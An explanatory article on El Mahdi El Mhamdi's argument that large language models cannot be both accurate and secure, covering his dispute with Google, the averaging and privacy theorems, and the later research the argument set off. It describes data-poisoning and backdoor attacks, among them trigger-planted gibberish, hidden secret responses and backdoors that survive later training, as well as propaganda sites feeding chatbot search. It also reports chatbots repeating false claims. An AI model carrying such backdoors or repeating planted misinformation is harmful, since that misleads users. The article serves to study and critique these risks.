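# El Mahdi El Mhamdi on ChatGPT and the deployment of large language models

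## The dispute with Google over a paper on large AI models

El Mahdi El Mhamdi is a machine-learning researcher and assistant professor at École Polytechnique, an engineering school near Paris. Until February 2023 he was also a research scientist at Google. He has argued in public that technology companies released chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Bard without any guarantee that the models behind them were secure. These large language models learn from enormous amounts of text to predict which word comes next. He calls a model secure if outsiders can neither manipulate it by planting material in its training data nor extract other people's private information from it. He and colleagues in Switzerland set out the mathematics behind his argument in a paper that caused friction between him and Google.

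Well before ChatGPT, El Mhamdi studied how to train models with unreliable participants. His doctoral thesis at EPFL, the federal institute of technology in Lausanne, dealt with distributed learning, where many machines or people jointly train one model and some of them may be broken or hostile. The usual method averages whatever the participants send in, so a single participant can move the result anywhere by sending a large enough number. El Mhamdi and his collaborators designed replacements for the average, including a rule called Krum. In *Robust Distributed Learning and Robust Learning Machines (Research Statement)*, El Mhamdi (2019) wrote that the field is of practical use because useful data rarely sit in one place, which gives learners a strong incentive to work together.

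In November 2019 he and the mathematician Lê Nguyên Hoang published *Le fabuleux chantier*, a French book on making artificial intelligence robustly beneficial. According to an undated Polytechnique Insights profile that still lists his job at Google, the book is about the scientific and social challenges of processing information at large scale. He has kept publishing since leaving Google. The bibliography page *El Mahdi El Mhamdi* lists at least 46 papers from 2017 to 2025, including one on planting hidden behaviour in language models during training, and IP Paris's research portal lists a conference paper of his from January 2026.

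### Two versions of one paper

El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022) posted *SoK* online on 30 September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. "SoK" stands for "systematization of knowledge", which is what security researchers call a survey that tries to draw a general conclusion from scattered results. The paper collects impossibility results, theorems that no method of a given kind can keep its error below a stated amount in every case, and argues that they bear on the models that companies were racing to build. It reports no new experiments. A revision followed on 9 May 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release. By then El Mhamdi had left Google and spoken to the press.

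| | Version of September 2022 | Version of May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Title | *SoK: On the Impossible Security of Very Large Foundation Models* | *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* |
| Authors | Seven | Eight, with Sébastien Rouault added |
| Request to regulators | Tighter restrictions, and audits before deployment as for drugs and vaccines | Presume that a model breaks the law until its developer proves otherwise; certify it before sale |
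| Moratorium | Large-scale development, deployment and commercialisation | Large-scale deployment and commercialisation |

"Foundation model" and "large AI model" mean much the same thing here, a very large trained model. Language models are the best-known kind. Rouault, the new author, also trained at EPFL. He co-founded the company Calicarpa in 2023 to work on information security and machine learning, according to his Swiss Cyber Storm conference biography, *Dr. Sébastien Rouault*. The revised paper lists El Mhamdi under Calicarpa too.

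The 2023 revision is more political. It names ChatGPT, Microsoft's New Bing and Bard as already in use, puts the burden of proof on developers, and says scientists should treat a call for a ban as a normal thing to publish. But several of the technical passages became milder. Differential privacy, the standard guarantee that removing one person's data barely changes the result of training, was "flawed" in the 2022 version and "not sufficient" in the revision. A popular belief about privacy in distributed training went from "extremely dangerous misinformation" to "extremely damaging misconception". The moratorium also got narrower, as the table shows, because the revision no longer asks anyone to stop developing large models.

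### El Mhamdi's account of leaving Google

El Mhamdi's own account appears in an April 2023 Bloomberg article, which Insurance Journal reprinted as *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023). The article draws on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former Google workers. It reports that the company rushed out Bard after ChatGPT's success, despite objections from some of its staff. El Mhamdi said he had left in February because Google refused to engage directly with ethical issues in AI.

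El Mhamdi said Google raised questions about his taking part in the research for the paper under the company's name. Defending the work would have meant going through a process, so he volunteered to drop his Google affiliation and sign with his academic one. He said that if you want to stay at Google, "you have to serve the system and not contradict it".

The paper is consistent with this account. Its 2022 title page lists El Mhamdi only under École Polytechnique, and the other six authors under EPFL or Tournesol, a non-profit association. El Mhamdi and colleagues wrote in a footnote that Google's approval system had long held up the paper because one of them had a second affiliation. They attached the footnote to a sentence accusing large technology companies of asking their researchers to "strike a positive tone" and of skewing the message of scientific publications. The footnote was already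 in the paper in September 2022, when El Mhamdi still worked for Google, and it stayed in the revision.

Neither the footnote nor the interview states how long the delay lasted or exactly what Google asked. The two sources are not independent, since El Mhamdi gave the interview and co-wrote the footnote. Google's reply in the article is general and does not address his paper. A spokesperson, Brian Gabriel, told Bloomberg that the company was still investing in the teams that apply its AI principles, and Google maintained that responsible AI remained a top priority.

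Some other facts make a slow approval plausible. Two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews at Google were almost entirely voluntary for products and features, but not for research papers. A researcher writing about the dangers of large models therefore faced a review that a team building a product on such a model could often skip. Google had also clashed with its researchers over this subject before. Kahn (2020) reported in *Google’s ouster of a top A.I. researcher may have come down to* that Timnit Gebru, a prominent AI researcher, left after the company asked her to withdraw a paper.

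No other interview, talk or post in which El Mhamdi discusses the episode has surfaced, in English, French or Arabic. Others have told stronger versions of the story, and the most detailed are by Baldur Bjarnason, a web developer in Iceland who writes about technology. In *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*, a note of 12 May 2023 named after the revised paper, Bjarnason wrote that the authors worked for Google at the time and "were forced to tone down v1". He went further in a newsletter the same month, *Google Bard is a glorious reinvention of black-hat SEO spam and keyword-stuffing*, writing that Google had "tried to censor" the paper, that this eventually led El Mhamdi to leave, and that the revision finally contained what the authors had wanted to write all along.

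Most of this goes beyond what El Mhamdi or his co-authors put on record. According to their footnote, only one of them had a Google affiliation. El Mhamdi's stated reason for leaving was broader than one paper. He described questions about his affiliation, and the footnote describes a delay. Neither mentions a request to change or withdraw the text, which is what Google did ask of Gebru. Calling a long delay an attempt at censorship is an interpretation, though a fair one, particularly given the sentence to which the footnote is attached.

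A comparison of the two texts gives little support to the claim that Google had the paper toned down. Bjarnason quoted a passage from the revised conclusion as an example of what the authors had supposedly been unable to publish. It contains the warning that large AI models "are bound to be dangerous" and that their rushed deployment threatens justice, public health and national and international security. The September 2022 version contains the same passage almost word for word, with "foundation models" in place of "large AI models". If Google did force the authors to soften that version, it still let them keep their most alarming paragraph, a complaint about Google, and a call for a moratorium that was wider than the later one. There may have been an earlier, harsher draft, but nobody has produced one.

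### From averaging to training

The authors wanted to publish an argument in two stages. They first described the data that large models learn from, then connected training such models to the much simpler problem of computing an average.

Most of the training data comes from people who are mostly unknown to the developer. There is too little checked text to train large models. The English Wikipedia has about 4 billion words, while a billion people each typing a page a day would produce some 10<sup>15</sup> words in a decade, around a hundred times the contents of all books. In the training data of PaLM, a large Google model of 2022, Wikipedia made up 4 per cent and social-media conversations made up half. Such text includes private matters, and some of it comes from fake accounts. El-Mhamdi and colleagues considered the option of training only on trustworthy sources, but they expected the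 smaller dataset to make models perform much worse.

The models are also very high-dimensional, meaning they have many parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The largest grew from 213 million parameters in 2017 to 1.6 trillion in early 2021. A person who types a page a day for ten years supplies about a million examples, or roughly one for every million parameters. That is too little data to tell with any precision where that person's writing would pull the model.

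Finally, users differ from one another, which is called heterogeneity. The paper gave the example of a sentence that begins "the greatest of all time tennis player is". Some people would finish it with Roger Federer, others with Novak Djokovic or Rafael Nadal, and no amount of further data would make them agree, whereas people who label photographs of cats mostly do agree. Heterogeneity makes an attacker's work easier, because a false contribution does not stand out when honest ones differ widely. Earlier theorems show that learning can resist poisoning, the planting of false or malicious training data, if most users are honest and each supplies enough data from the same distribution. The paper's pessimistic conclusions apply to data that do not meet these conditions.

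The link to averaging comes from the way training works. Suppose there are $N$ users, and user $n$ has the dataset $D_n$. For a model with parameters $\theta$, let $L_n(\theta, D_n)$ measure how badly the model fits that user's data. Training looks for the $\theta$ that makes the total as small as possible:

$$\text{Loss}(\theta) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} L_n(\theta, D_n) + R(\theta)$$

where $R$ is a penalty that keeps the parameters in check. To reduce the loss, the training program computes its gradient, a vector with one entry per parameter that points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves $\theta$ a little the opposite way. It then repeats this many times. The gradient can be written as an average with one vector for each user:

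$$\nabla \text{Loss} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} x_n, \qquad x_n = N\,\nabla L_n + \nabla R$$

Each training step averages users' vectors. Statisticians call this mean estimation, and there are proven limits on how accurate it can be when some users lie or when the result must protect each user's privacy. The authors reasoned that training inherits these limits.

They supported the step with an example from least squares, the standard method for fitting a line to points. If each user's loss is the squared distance $\lVert \theta - x_n \rVert_2^2$ and there is no penalty, the $\theta$ with the smallest total loss is exactly the mean of the $x_n$. Averaging is therefore a very simple learning problem, and a method that could solve every learning problem securely would have to solve this one. No method can, so no such universal method exists.

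That reasoning is sound, but it is about methods that must work for all problems, so it does not show that a particular model trained on a particular collection of text must fail. Computer scientists have known since the 1930s that no procedure can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop, yet programmers still prove that particular programs do. The limits on averaging are also worst-case results. Any method goes badly wrong on some set of vectors, and the gradients of real users may or may not resemble that set. The error in these theorems is also a distance between vectors, and for a model with a trillion parameters, we can infer little from that distance alone about what the chatbot will write.

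The theorems also assume that an attacker can send the developer an arbitrary vector, whereas someone who wants to corrupt a chatbot can usually only put text where its developer will collect it. To connect the two, the paper uses a 2022 result by three of its authors and a fourth researcher, which shows that for any attack with false gradients there is a set of poisoned data that does about as much harm. The proof covers two simple kinds of model, linear and logistic regression, in a setting where each user also has a personal model. It relies on assumptions, including convexity, that the neural networks behind chatbots do not satisfy. The 2022 version of the paper acknowledges that the equivalence holds only in a restricted setting, and treats it as a strong hint about other settings.

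In another footnote of that version, El-Mhamdi and colleagues also conceded that specific models may escape the impossibility result, "e.g., if they do not learn anything", but they saw no clear reason why transformers, the type of network behind language models, should be a drastic exception. Assuming that the result applies unless there is a clear reason otherwise is a sensible enough rule for engineers, since whoever sells a system ought to be able to explain why it is safe. But this is weaker than a proof that transformers are unsafe. The revision omits the footnote.

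Bloomberg's reporters, paraphrasing El Mhamdi, wrote that the paper had shown it to be "mathematically impossible" for such models to be large, robust and privacy-preserving. Both versions of the abstract make a weaker claim, that the known limits amount to a "compelling case" against models that combine high accuracy with security. The Bloomberg sentence omits accuracy, which is essential to the argument. In 2022 the authors described their main claim as a trade-off in which security requires a large loss of performance, so a developer who accepted a much worse model could in principle have a secure one. The word "impossible" does appear in both titles, however, and the revised abstract asserts a "fundamental impossibility" of models that are "arbitrarily accurate and secure".

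## Data poisoning and misinformation in chatbots

A model trained on unfiltered web text learns most from whoever publishes most. El-Mhamdi and colleagues argued that this favours disinformation campaigns, because their backers probably spend orders of magnitude more than anyone spends on reliable public information. The campaigns therefore produce far more text and video, some of it automatically. The researchers expected models trained on a web crawl to learn more from these campaigns than from good sources, even with a robust training method. Fake accounts can also like and share harmful posts, and recommendation systems such as YouTube's may treat this activity as a sign of quality.

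El-Mhamdi and colleagues argued that removing every fake account would not be enough. Real people also write hate speech, bully others and spread false information, sometimes because a campaign has encouraged them by liking and sharing their posts. The paper also discusses "mute news", important matters that get too little coverage, such as climate change, human rights abuses and the danger of COVID-19 in March 2020. A model that repeats what most people write about will tend to leave such matters out, and some propaganda aims to have them left out. The paper cites research which found that most Chinese disinformation seems to distract the public from controversial topics. It concludes that fitting a model to past data is itself a political choice that favours the status quo.

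El Mhamdi discussed poisoned datasets and AI-generated propaganda on the podcast *Practical AI* in March 2019, well before ChatGPT. The argument that campaigns will publish more than reliable sources comes from the joint paper.

### The limit on poisoned averages

The mathematical part of the argument relies on the link between training and averaging. Suppose $N$ users each send the developer one vector within a distance $\Delta$ of zero. Of these users, $f$ are poisoners, who may send any such vector, and the rest are honest. The developer wants the average of the honest users' vectors but does not know who is honest.

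In a small example with ten users, one poisoner and $\Delta = 1$, each user sends a single number. Nine users send −1 and one sends +1.

If the user who sent +1 is the poisoner, the honest average is −1. If the poisoner is one of the nine who sent −1, the honest users are eight who sent −1 and one who sent +1, and their average is −7/9, or about −0.78. The developer sees the same ten numbers in both cases and so has to give the same answer. The safest answer is the midpoint, about −0.89, which is off by about 0.11 in either case. Any other answer would be off by more in one of them.

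The general proof works the same way. Let $u$ be a vector of length 1, which fixes a direction. Suppose $N-f$ users send $-\Delta u$ and $f$ users send $+\Delta u$. If the poisoners are the users who sent $+\Delta u$, the honest average is $-\Delta u$. If they are instead $f$ of the users who sent $-\Delta u$, the honest average is

$$\frac{-(N-2f)\,\Delta u + f\,\Delta u}{N-f} = -\Delta u + \frac{2f}{N-f}\,\Delta u$$

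The distance between these two averages is $2f\Delta/(N-f)$. An estimate cannot be closer than half that distance to both of them, so it misses at least one honest average by

$$\frac{f\Delta}{N-f}$$

or more. The paper's Theorem 2 has a slightly weaker bound, on the squared distance, but its proof gives this one.

A lying minority can look exactly like a sincere one. A developer who discards the lone +1 is safe from one liar but may be silencing the only honest dissenter. More computing power does not help, because the ten numbers do not contain the answer. The bound also grows with $\Delta$, so it quantifies the advantage that heterogeneity gives an attacker.

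The theorem's minimum error is less alarming when poisoners are rare, because it shrinks in proportion to their share. If the developer enforces the radius $\Delta$ by shortening any vector that exceeds it, even a plain average is off by at most $2f\Delta/N$, or 0.2 in the example with ten users. That is less than twice the theorem's minimum, so the minimum is close to the real worst case.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues also gave an example in which one user in a thousand is malicious and the model has $10^{12}$ parameters. They argued that the squared distance between the estimate and the honest average then cannot go below about $10^6$. This assumes that $\Delta$ grows like the square root of the number of parameters, which makes it $10^6$ here. Multiplying $\Delta$ by $f/(N-f)$, which is about 0.001, gives a minimum distance of about 1,000, or about $10^6$ when squared.

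A squared error of a million means an error of 1,000, which is only 0.1 per cent of a radius of $10^6$. If the error were spread evenly over all the parameters, it would probably do little harm, because each entry of the average would be off by about 0.001, while a typical entry of a user's vector is about 1.

An attacker has no reason to spread the error evenly, though. The proof works for any direction $u$, so the attacker can point the whole error in the most useful direction. The radius may also be the wrong comparison. When honest users pull in many different directions, their vectors largely cancel, and the honest average can be much shorter than $10^6$. An error of 1,000 might then be larger than the average. The authors thought one poisoner in a thousand was extremely optimistic, since Facebook removed 6 billion fake accounts in 2019. But text from accounts that Facebook removes does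 not necessarily reach a language model.

### From the theorem to a claim about ChatGPT

The result reached a wider audience through an essay by Bjarnason, *The poisoning of ChatGPT*. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2023) quoted a passage from it on his blog on 25 May 2023, in *On the Poisoning of LLMs*, without naming its author. In the passage, Bjarnason points out that OpenAI would have to update ChatGPT's training data at some point, since the data stopped in 2021. Outsiders would then have only the company's word that it had filtered out keyword manipulation and other attacks. Bjarnason writes that El Mhamdi had "posited" that filtering them out well enough is mathematically impossible.

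The theorem does apply to one kind of filter, a program that looks only at the users' vectors, discards the suspicious ones and averages the rest. Such a program is a method of estimating the average, so it cannot beat the bound. But it may still reduce the error a great deal, from unlimited with an unprotected average to something near $f\Delta/(N-f)$.

Developers can also use information that the theorem leaves out. They can check who runs a website and when it appeared, compare its contents with reliable sources, or notice that a thousand sites have published the same article. In the example with ten users, knowing that the person who sent +1 is real would settle the question. El-Mhamdi and colleagues evidently agreed that such information helps, because they asked for more research on certifying the people who supply data.

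"Mathematically impossible" is therefore too strong a claim about the filtering that companies actually do. Bjarnason's complaint about secrecy is sound even without the theorem, because OpenAI did not publish how it vetted its data and outsiders could not tell how well the filtering worked.

### Experiments on poisoned training data

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, published the best-known test of poisoning in October 2025 with the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) of clean text per parameter, so larger models received proportionally more.

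The researchers wanted to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the user's message contains a certain trigger. In this case the trigger made the model write gibberish. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data and compared each model's output with and without the trigger.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training data. Earlier researchers had usually assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison. Souly and colleagues found that the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their percentage. They saw the same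 pattern when they poisoned the fine-tuning of two already trained models, Llama 3.1 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Increasing the clean data for Llama from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

The weakness found in the experiment supports El Mhamdi's general warning, but it does not follow from Theorem 2, which is a bound on averages. The theorem's minimum error is proportional to the poisoners' share. If poisoners were 0.00016 per cent of users, the minimum error would be less than two millionths of $\Delta$, which gives almost no reason to expect an attack to succeed.

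The study also had a much narrower target than a disinformation campaign, which aims to make the model give false answers to ordinary questions, with no trigger. A trigger phrase is rare, so the clean data probably contain almost nothing that would teach the model a different response to it. Someone who wants a chatbot to give false answers about vaccines, however, has to compete with everything else on the web about vaccines. The figure of 250 documents should therefore not be taken as an estimate of how many it would take to change those answers.

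Anthropic said in its account of the study that it was unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviour, such as bypassing safety measures. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. They found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a related backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

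Some researchers doubted that poisoning would work outside the laboratory. In *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development*, He, Xing and colleagues (2025) objected that most studies assume the attacker can get material into the training data. Companies clean that data first. For its Llama models, Meta removed unsafe pages and used both fixed rules and other models to filter out low-quality text. The data for later training stages come from people working under the developer's supervision, so outsiders have even less access to that data.

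He and colleagues also argued that an attacker who poisons one stage of training does not control the next. Fine-tuning on human preferences, for example, may dilute or cancel what the model learned before. They wanted researchers to study realistic routes of attack, including the programs that collect web pages, and did not conclude that poisoning is harmless.

The argument about later training has since become weaker. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that backdoors planted only during pretraining survived later training on clean data in models of up to 4 billion parameters, and worked better in the larger ones. But they assumed that the poisoned documents were already in the training data, so their study doesn't answer the objection about cleaning.

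It is unclear how hard it is to get poisoned text past data cleaning. Souly and colleagues cited a 2023 estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's text, which would be about 0.27 per cent of one common training dataset. That is over a thousand times the share of poisoned text in the training data of their own largest model. Anthropic was more optimistic, describing poisoning as "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to commit to the poisoned text first and the developer can then inspect both the data and the finished model. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes a growing online movement that spreads corrupted material as a protest against AI.

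El Mhamdi later co-wrote *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025), which bears on whether inspecting training data is enough. The researchers taught language models secret responses to secret prompts, although neither appeared anywhere in the data. They needed to poison less than 0.005 per cent of the training text, and the models' performance on standard tests did not suffer. They presented the work in 2026 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference.

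The researchers designed the method to protect dataset owners, who could use the secrets to prove that a company had trained a model on their data. But the method also means that a developer cannot rule out hidden behaviour just by searching the data for the unwanted output. It is still far from an attack on ChatGPT, because the largest model tested had 1.4 billion parameters, the secrets were meaningless strings, and the researchers needed to know the target model's design.

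### False pages that chatbots find by search

False text can also reach a chatbot's users without entering any training data. Many chatbots now search the web while answering and add the pages they find to the model's input. The model writes its answer from those pages, with no change to its parameters. A false page can therefore affect answers within hours, and the effect may end when the search system stops returning that page. Theorem 2 does not apply here because no one averages users' vectors at this point.

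In February 2026, a journalist showed how little effort it can take to get chatbots to repeat misinformation. *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026) describes how the journalist spent 20 minutes writing an article for a personal website about the best technology reporters at eating hot dogs. The article cited a nonexistent championship and ranked its author first. Within 24 hours, Google's Gemini app, the AI answers in Google Search and ChatGPT all repeated the ranking, though Claude did not. The chatbots sometimes noted that the article might be a joke, so the journalist added "this is not satire" to the page, and for a while they seemed to treat it more seriously.

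The chatbots almost certainly found the page by searching, not through poisoned training data as the title of Schneier's post suggests. No company collects new data, trains a model on it and releases the result within a day. The test was very easy, because nobody else had written about the subject.

Political propagandists exploit the same weakness on a larger scale. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported on Pravda, a Moscow-based network of websites. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), NewsGuard thought the network aimed to influence chatbots more than human readers. Mezha, a Ukrainian news site, reported that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33 per cent of the time in NewsGuard's test.

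NewsGuard's wider audits cover false claims about current news from any source. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that the share of answers with false information rose from 18 per cent in 2024 to 35 per cent in August 2025. The rate was 57 per cent for Inflection's chatbot, 40 per cent for ChatGPT and 10 per cent for Claude, whose rate had not changed in a year. The average for 11 chatbots was still more than 28 per cent in January 2026, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026).

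These figures do not measure how often an ordinary user gets a false answer. NewsGuard asks only about claims it already knows to be false, and in 2025 some of its prompts were worded as if the claim were true or were written to get around the chatbot's safeguards. The January audit used just ten claims, so one or two unusual ones could noticeably change the result.

The rise in 2025 probably came more from search than from training. In 2024 most chatbots declined to answer many questions about news and politics. Mezha reported that, according to NewsGuard editor McKenzie Sadeghi, they had since begun to answer from live search results, which propagandists can fill with false pages. When NewsGuard asked about a fabricated report that the speaker of Moldova's parliament had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep, six chatbots repeated it as fact, Euronews (2025) reported. Several linked to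 Pravda sites, which is direct evidence that they drew on search results.

Chatbots may also pick up misinformation through training. INSS (2026), an Israeli security research institute, warned in a memo that the Pravda network had placed manipulated content in several language editions of Wikipedia. Chatbots can find that content by search, and developers can also collect it for training. Auditors who record only a chatbot's answers cannot tell whether the content came from search or training unless the answer links to its source.

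In an audit from the second half of 2026, the British think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models about claims made by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian propaganda organisation under EU sanctions. About one in six answers supported or amplified the claims, according to InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026). Another 31 per cent used the claims without naming their source, and 52 per cent explicitly rebutted them. In one answer, a Mistral model confirmed a false story about Ukrainian officials mining cryptocurrency at state power stations and cited the foundation as its source.

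For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index chose topics with little or no mainstream coverage. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in 70 per cent of 128 answers, and Mistral Large in 71 per cent. Claude had been among the most accurate chatbots in NewsGuard's 2025 audit. The two audits are not directly comparable, but a model that does well on widely reported stories can evidently do badly on subjects where almost all the coverage comes from propagandists.

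Showing propaganda is different from endorsing it. In September 2026, Reporters Without Borders found that most chatbots gave users access to content from EU-sanctioned Russian state outlets, according to The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026). GDI considered it acceptable for a chatbot to cite such a site if it clearly names the source and corrects false claims, but found that the models often did not do this.

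These results change the paper's warning somewhat. Propagandists only need to publish more than everyone else on one topic, which is easy when hardly anyone else covers it. El-Mhamdi and colleagues worried that models would ignore mute news. On the topics GDI tested, the models instead answered from the sites that had filled the gap. GDI proposed that chatbots exclude sites on a regularly updated list of publishers tied to hostile states. That might work against the Pravda network, but it would not have excluded the hot-dog article.

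## Private data in language models and phone keyboards

El-Mhamdi and colleagues argued that the most accurate models also endanger privacy, because they memorise particular training examples and may later reproduce them. They cited experiments in which models performed best when they fitted every training example, and theoretical work suggesting that a model may have to memorise examples to do well on new text. If the training data include private messages, a stranger who types the right prompt may be able to extract them.

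Google's researchers knew of this risk. In *Privacy Considerations in Large Language Models*, a post on the company's research blog, Carlini (2020) warned that language models could leak details of their training data and that private data would raise further issues.

The joint paper's main example is the phone keyboard. WhatsApp and Signal encrypt messages so that only the recipient can read them, but they do so only after the user presses send. Until then, the keyboard app has access to the plain text, and many keyboards learn from it to suggest the next word. The app could pass on what it has learned to a larger model elsewhere, and spyware on the phone could copy the text itself. El-Mhamdi and colleagues thought nearly all users were probably unaware of this.

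They pointed out that in 2018 Google researchers had trained models on keyboard text from around the world. The researchers used federated learning, in which each phone trains the model on its own text and sends back only the resulting changes, which a server averages. According to *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023), what people type on Google's keyboard stays on their devices during this process, and Google adds differential privacy "where possible". Google has good reason to want the data, since training directly on it improves next-word prediction, as Xu and Zhang (2024) reported in *Advances in private training for production on-device language models*. *Improving Gboard language models via private federated analytics* (Sun and Sun, 2024) described how Google finds words on people's phones that its dictionaries lack.

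The keyboard example describes a possible leak. The paper gives no case in which someone recovered a private message from a keyboard model.

### Differential privacy and Theorem 1

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change the result of training. Let $M$ be a program that estimates the average of the users' vectors $\vec{x} = (x_1, \dots, x_N)$, and let $\vec{x}_{-n}$ be the same list without user $n$. The program has user-level $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ differential privacy if, for every user $n$ and every set $X$ of possible results,

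$$\mathbb{P}\left[M(\vec{x}) \in X\right] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \mathbb{P}\left[M(\vec{x}_{-n}) \in X\right] + \delta$$

The set $X$ can stand for anything an attacker hopes to see. Suppose a model trained without Anna's data has a 1 per cent chance of correctly naming the drug she takes. If $\varepsilon = 1$, adding her data can raise that chance to at most about 2.7 per cent, plus $\delta$, which is normally tiny. If $\varepsilon = 3$, the limit is about 20 per cent, and if $\varepsilon = 5$, this bound sets no limit, because $e^5$ is more than 100.

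Developers usually achieve this by capping the length of each user's vector at $\Delta$ and adding random noise to the average. One user can move the average by roughly $\Delta/N$, so noise of about that size in each of the $d$ parameters hides whether the user took part. Over all the parameters, the squared noise adds up to about $d\Delta^2/N^2$. The total noise needed therefore grows with the size of the model and shrinks with the number of users.

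Theorem 1, which the authors adapted from earlier work, shows that no other method can do very much better. For any differentially private method there is some set of users' vectors on which the mean squared error is at least of the order of

$$\frac{\sigma(\varepsilon, \delta)\, d\, \Delta^2}{N^2 (\log 2d)^4}$$

where $\sigma$ does not fall as the privacy requirement gets stricter. El-Mhamdi and colleagues again assumed that $\Delta$ grows like $\sqrt{d}$. They then left out $\sigma$ and the logarithm, which gave them $d^2/N^2$, and concluded that an accurate model needs far fewer parameters than it has users. A model with trillions of parameters cannot meet that condition, since there are only a few billion people.

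The logarithm matters more than this suggests. With $d = 10^{12}$ parameters and $N = 10^9$ users, $d^2/N^2$ is $10^6$. The natural logarithm of $2d$ is about 28.3, and dividing by its fourth power, about 640,000, lowers the bound to about 1.6. The users' vectors can have a squared length of up to $10^{12}$, so an error of that size is negligible. The theorem also contains $\sigma$ and an unstated constant, which could change the figure considerably. Still, the formula alone does not show that a trillion-parameter model trained on a billion people's text must be inaccurate.

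The authors' condition makes more sense for the usual method of adding noise, which does not benefit from the logarithm. In the same example, the noise has a total length of about $d/N$, or 1,000, before any adjustment for $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. If the users' vectors pointed in unrelated directions, they would mostly cancel, and their average would have a length of only about $\sqrt{d/N}$, or 32, far less than the noise. On these assumptions, the noise exceeds the average whenever $d$ is greater than $N$, which is close to what the authors claimed.

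But people who write the same language pull a model in related directions. If everybody's vectors had just 1 per cent of their length in common, the average would have a length of about 10,000, ten times that of the noise. Random noise also does less harm than a poisoner's error of the same size, because nobody chose its direction.

Keyboards are an easier case than chatbots because a phone keyboard can use a fairly small model. With ten million parameters and a billion users, $d^2/N^2$ is only 0.0001. The paper nevertheless applied Theorem 1 to keyboards and concluded that properly protected models would be "(provably) far from achieving maximal accuracy". Its simplified formula does not support this for a model of that size. Google's Peter Kairouz took the opposite view in a 2024 talk, *Navigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, and held that federated learning combined with user-level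 differential privacy can systematically reduce many of the risks, though this requires more computation.

### Privacy claims that the paper rejects

The combination matters because federated learning alone may still leak private messages. El-Mhamdi and colleagues objected to many researchers' description of it as private in itself. They argued that its purpose is to produce a model as good as one trained in a single data centre, so if the centrally trained model would memorise a message, the federated one may too. Encrypting what the phones send does not prevent the leak, which comes from the finished model. They also complained that developers had used the belief that federated learning is private to justify systems for detecting COVID-19 that had no differential privacy.

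They also criticised protecting each word or item of data separately instead of each person. Suppose $\varepsilon = 3$ for each item and someone mentions the same secret in five emails. The simplest calculation adds up the five values, and $e^{15}$ is about 3.3 million, so the guarantee is meaningless. They acknowledged that more careful accounting gives a better figure, but that figure also worsens quickly with repetition. When the guarantee is meaningless, the mathematics no longer rules out that the model will reveal the secret, though this does not prove that it will.

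Another claim concerns fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. A 2022 paper said in its title that large language models can be "strong differentially private learners", but its method protected only the fine-tuning data. Anything the model had already memorised stayed in it. Google's own researchers have since made the same criticism. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) wrote that calling such a model private can create a false sense of security, especially if anyone can download it and search it for memorised text.

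Companies can also advertise differential privacy while choosing a very large $\varepsilon$. The paper's example is Apple's iOS 10, with $\varepsilon = 14$, which allows the probability of a revealing result to rise by a factor of 1.2 million. Some companies do not state their $\varepsilon$, protect only part of the data they collect, or keep collecting data from the same people, which makes the leaks add up. El-Mhamdi and colleagues wanted legislators to require an $\varepsilon$ much smaller than 1.

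### How much language models memorise

The argument against federated learning relies on the strong premise that large models "fit and memorize their entire training dataset". Later measurements contradict it. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much of a text a model had memorised by how much further the model could compress it than general knowledge of the language would allow. When they trained small models on random strings, which contain no general patterns to learn, the models stored at most about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used the same approach on another family of models. Capacity again grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, but at only about 0.8 bits per parameter.

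Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store 3.6 gigabytes, or about 0.05 per cent of that text. Compression would let it hold somewhat more, but still far less than the whole dataset.

When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models memorised individual examples until they reached their storage capacity and then began to learn general patterns. With enough data, the models reproduced passages from their training text hardly more often than passages they had never seen. A standard test of whether a text was in the training data then did no better than guessing for an average text. However, the researchers had carefully removed duplicates, which are common in ordinary web data.

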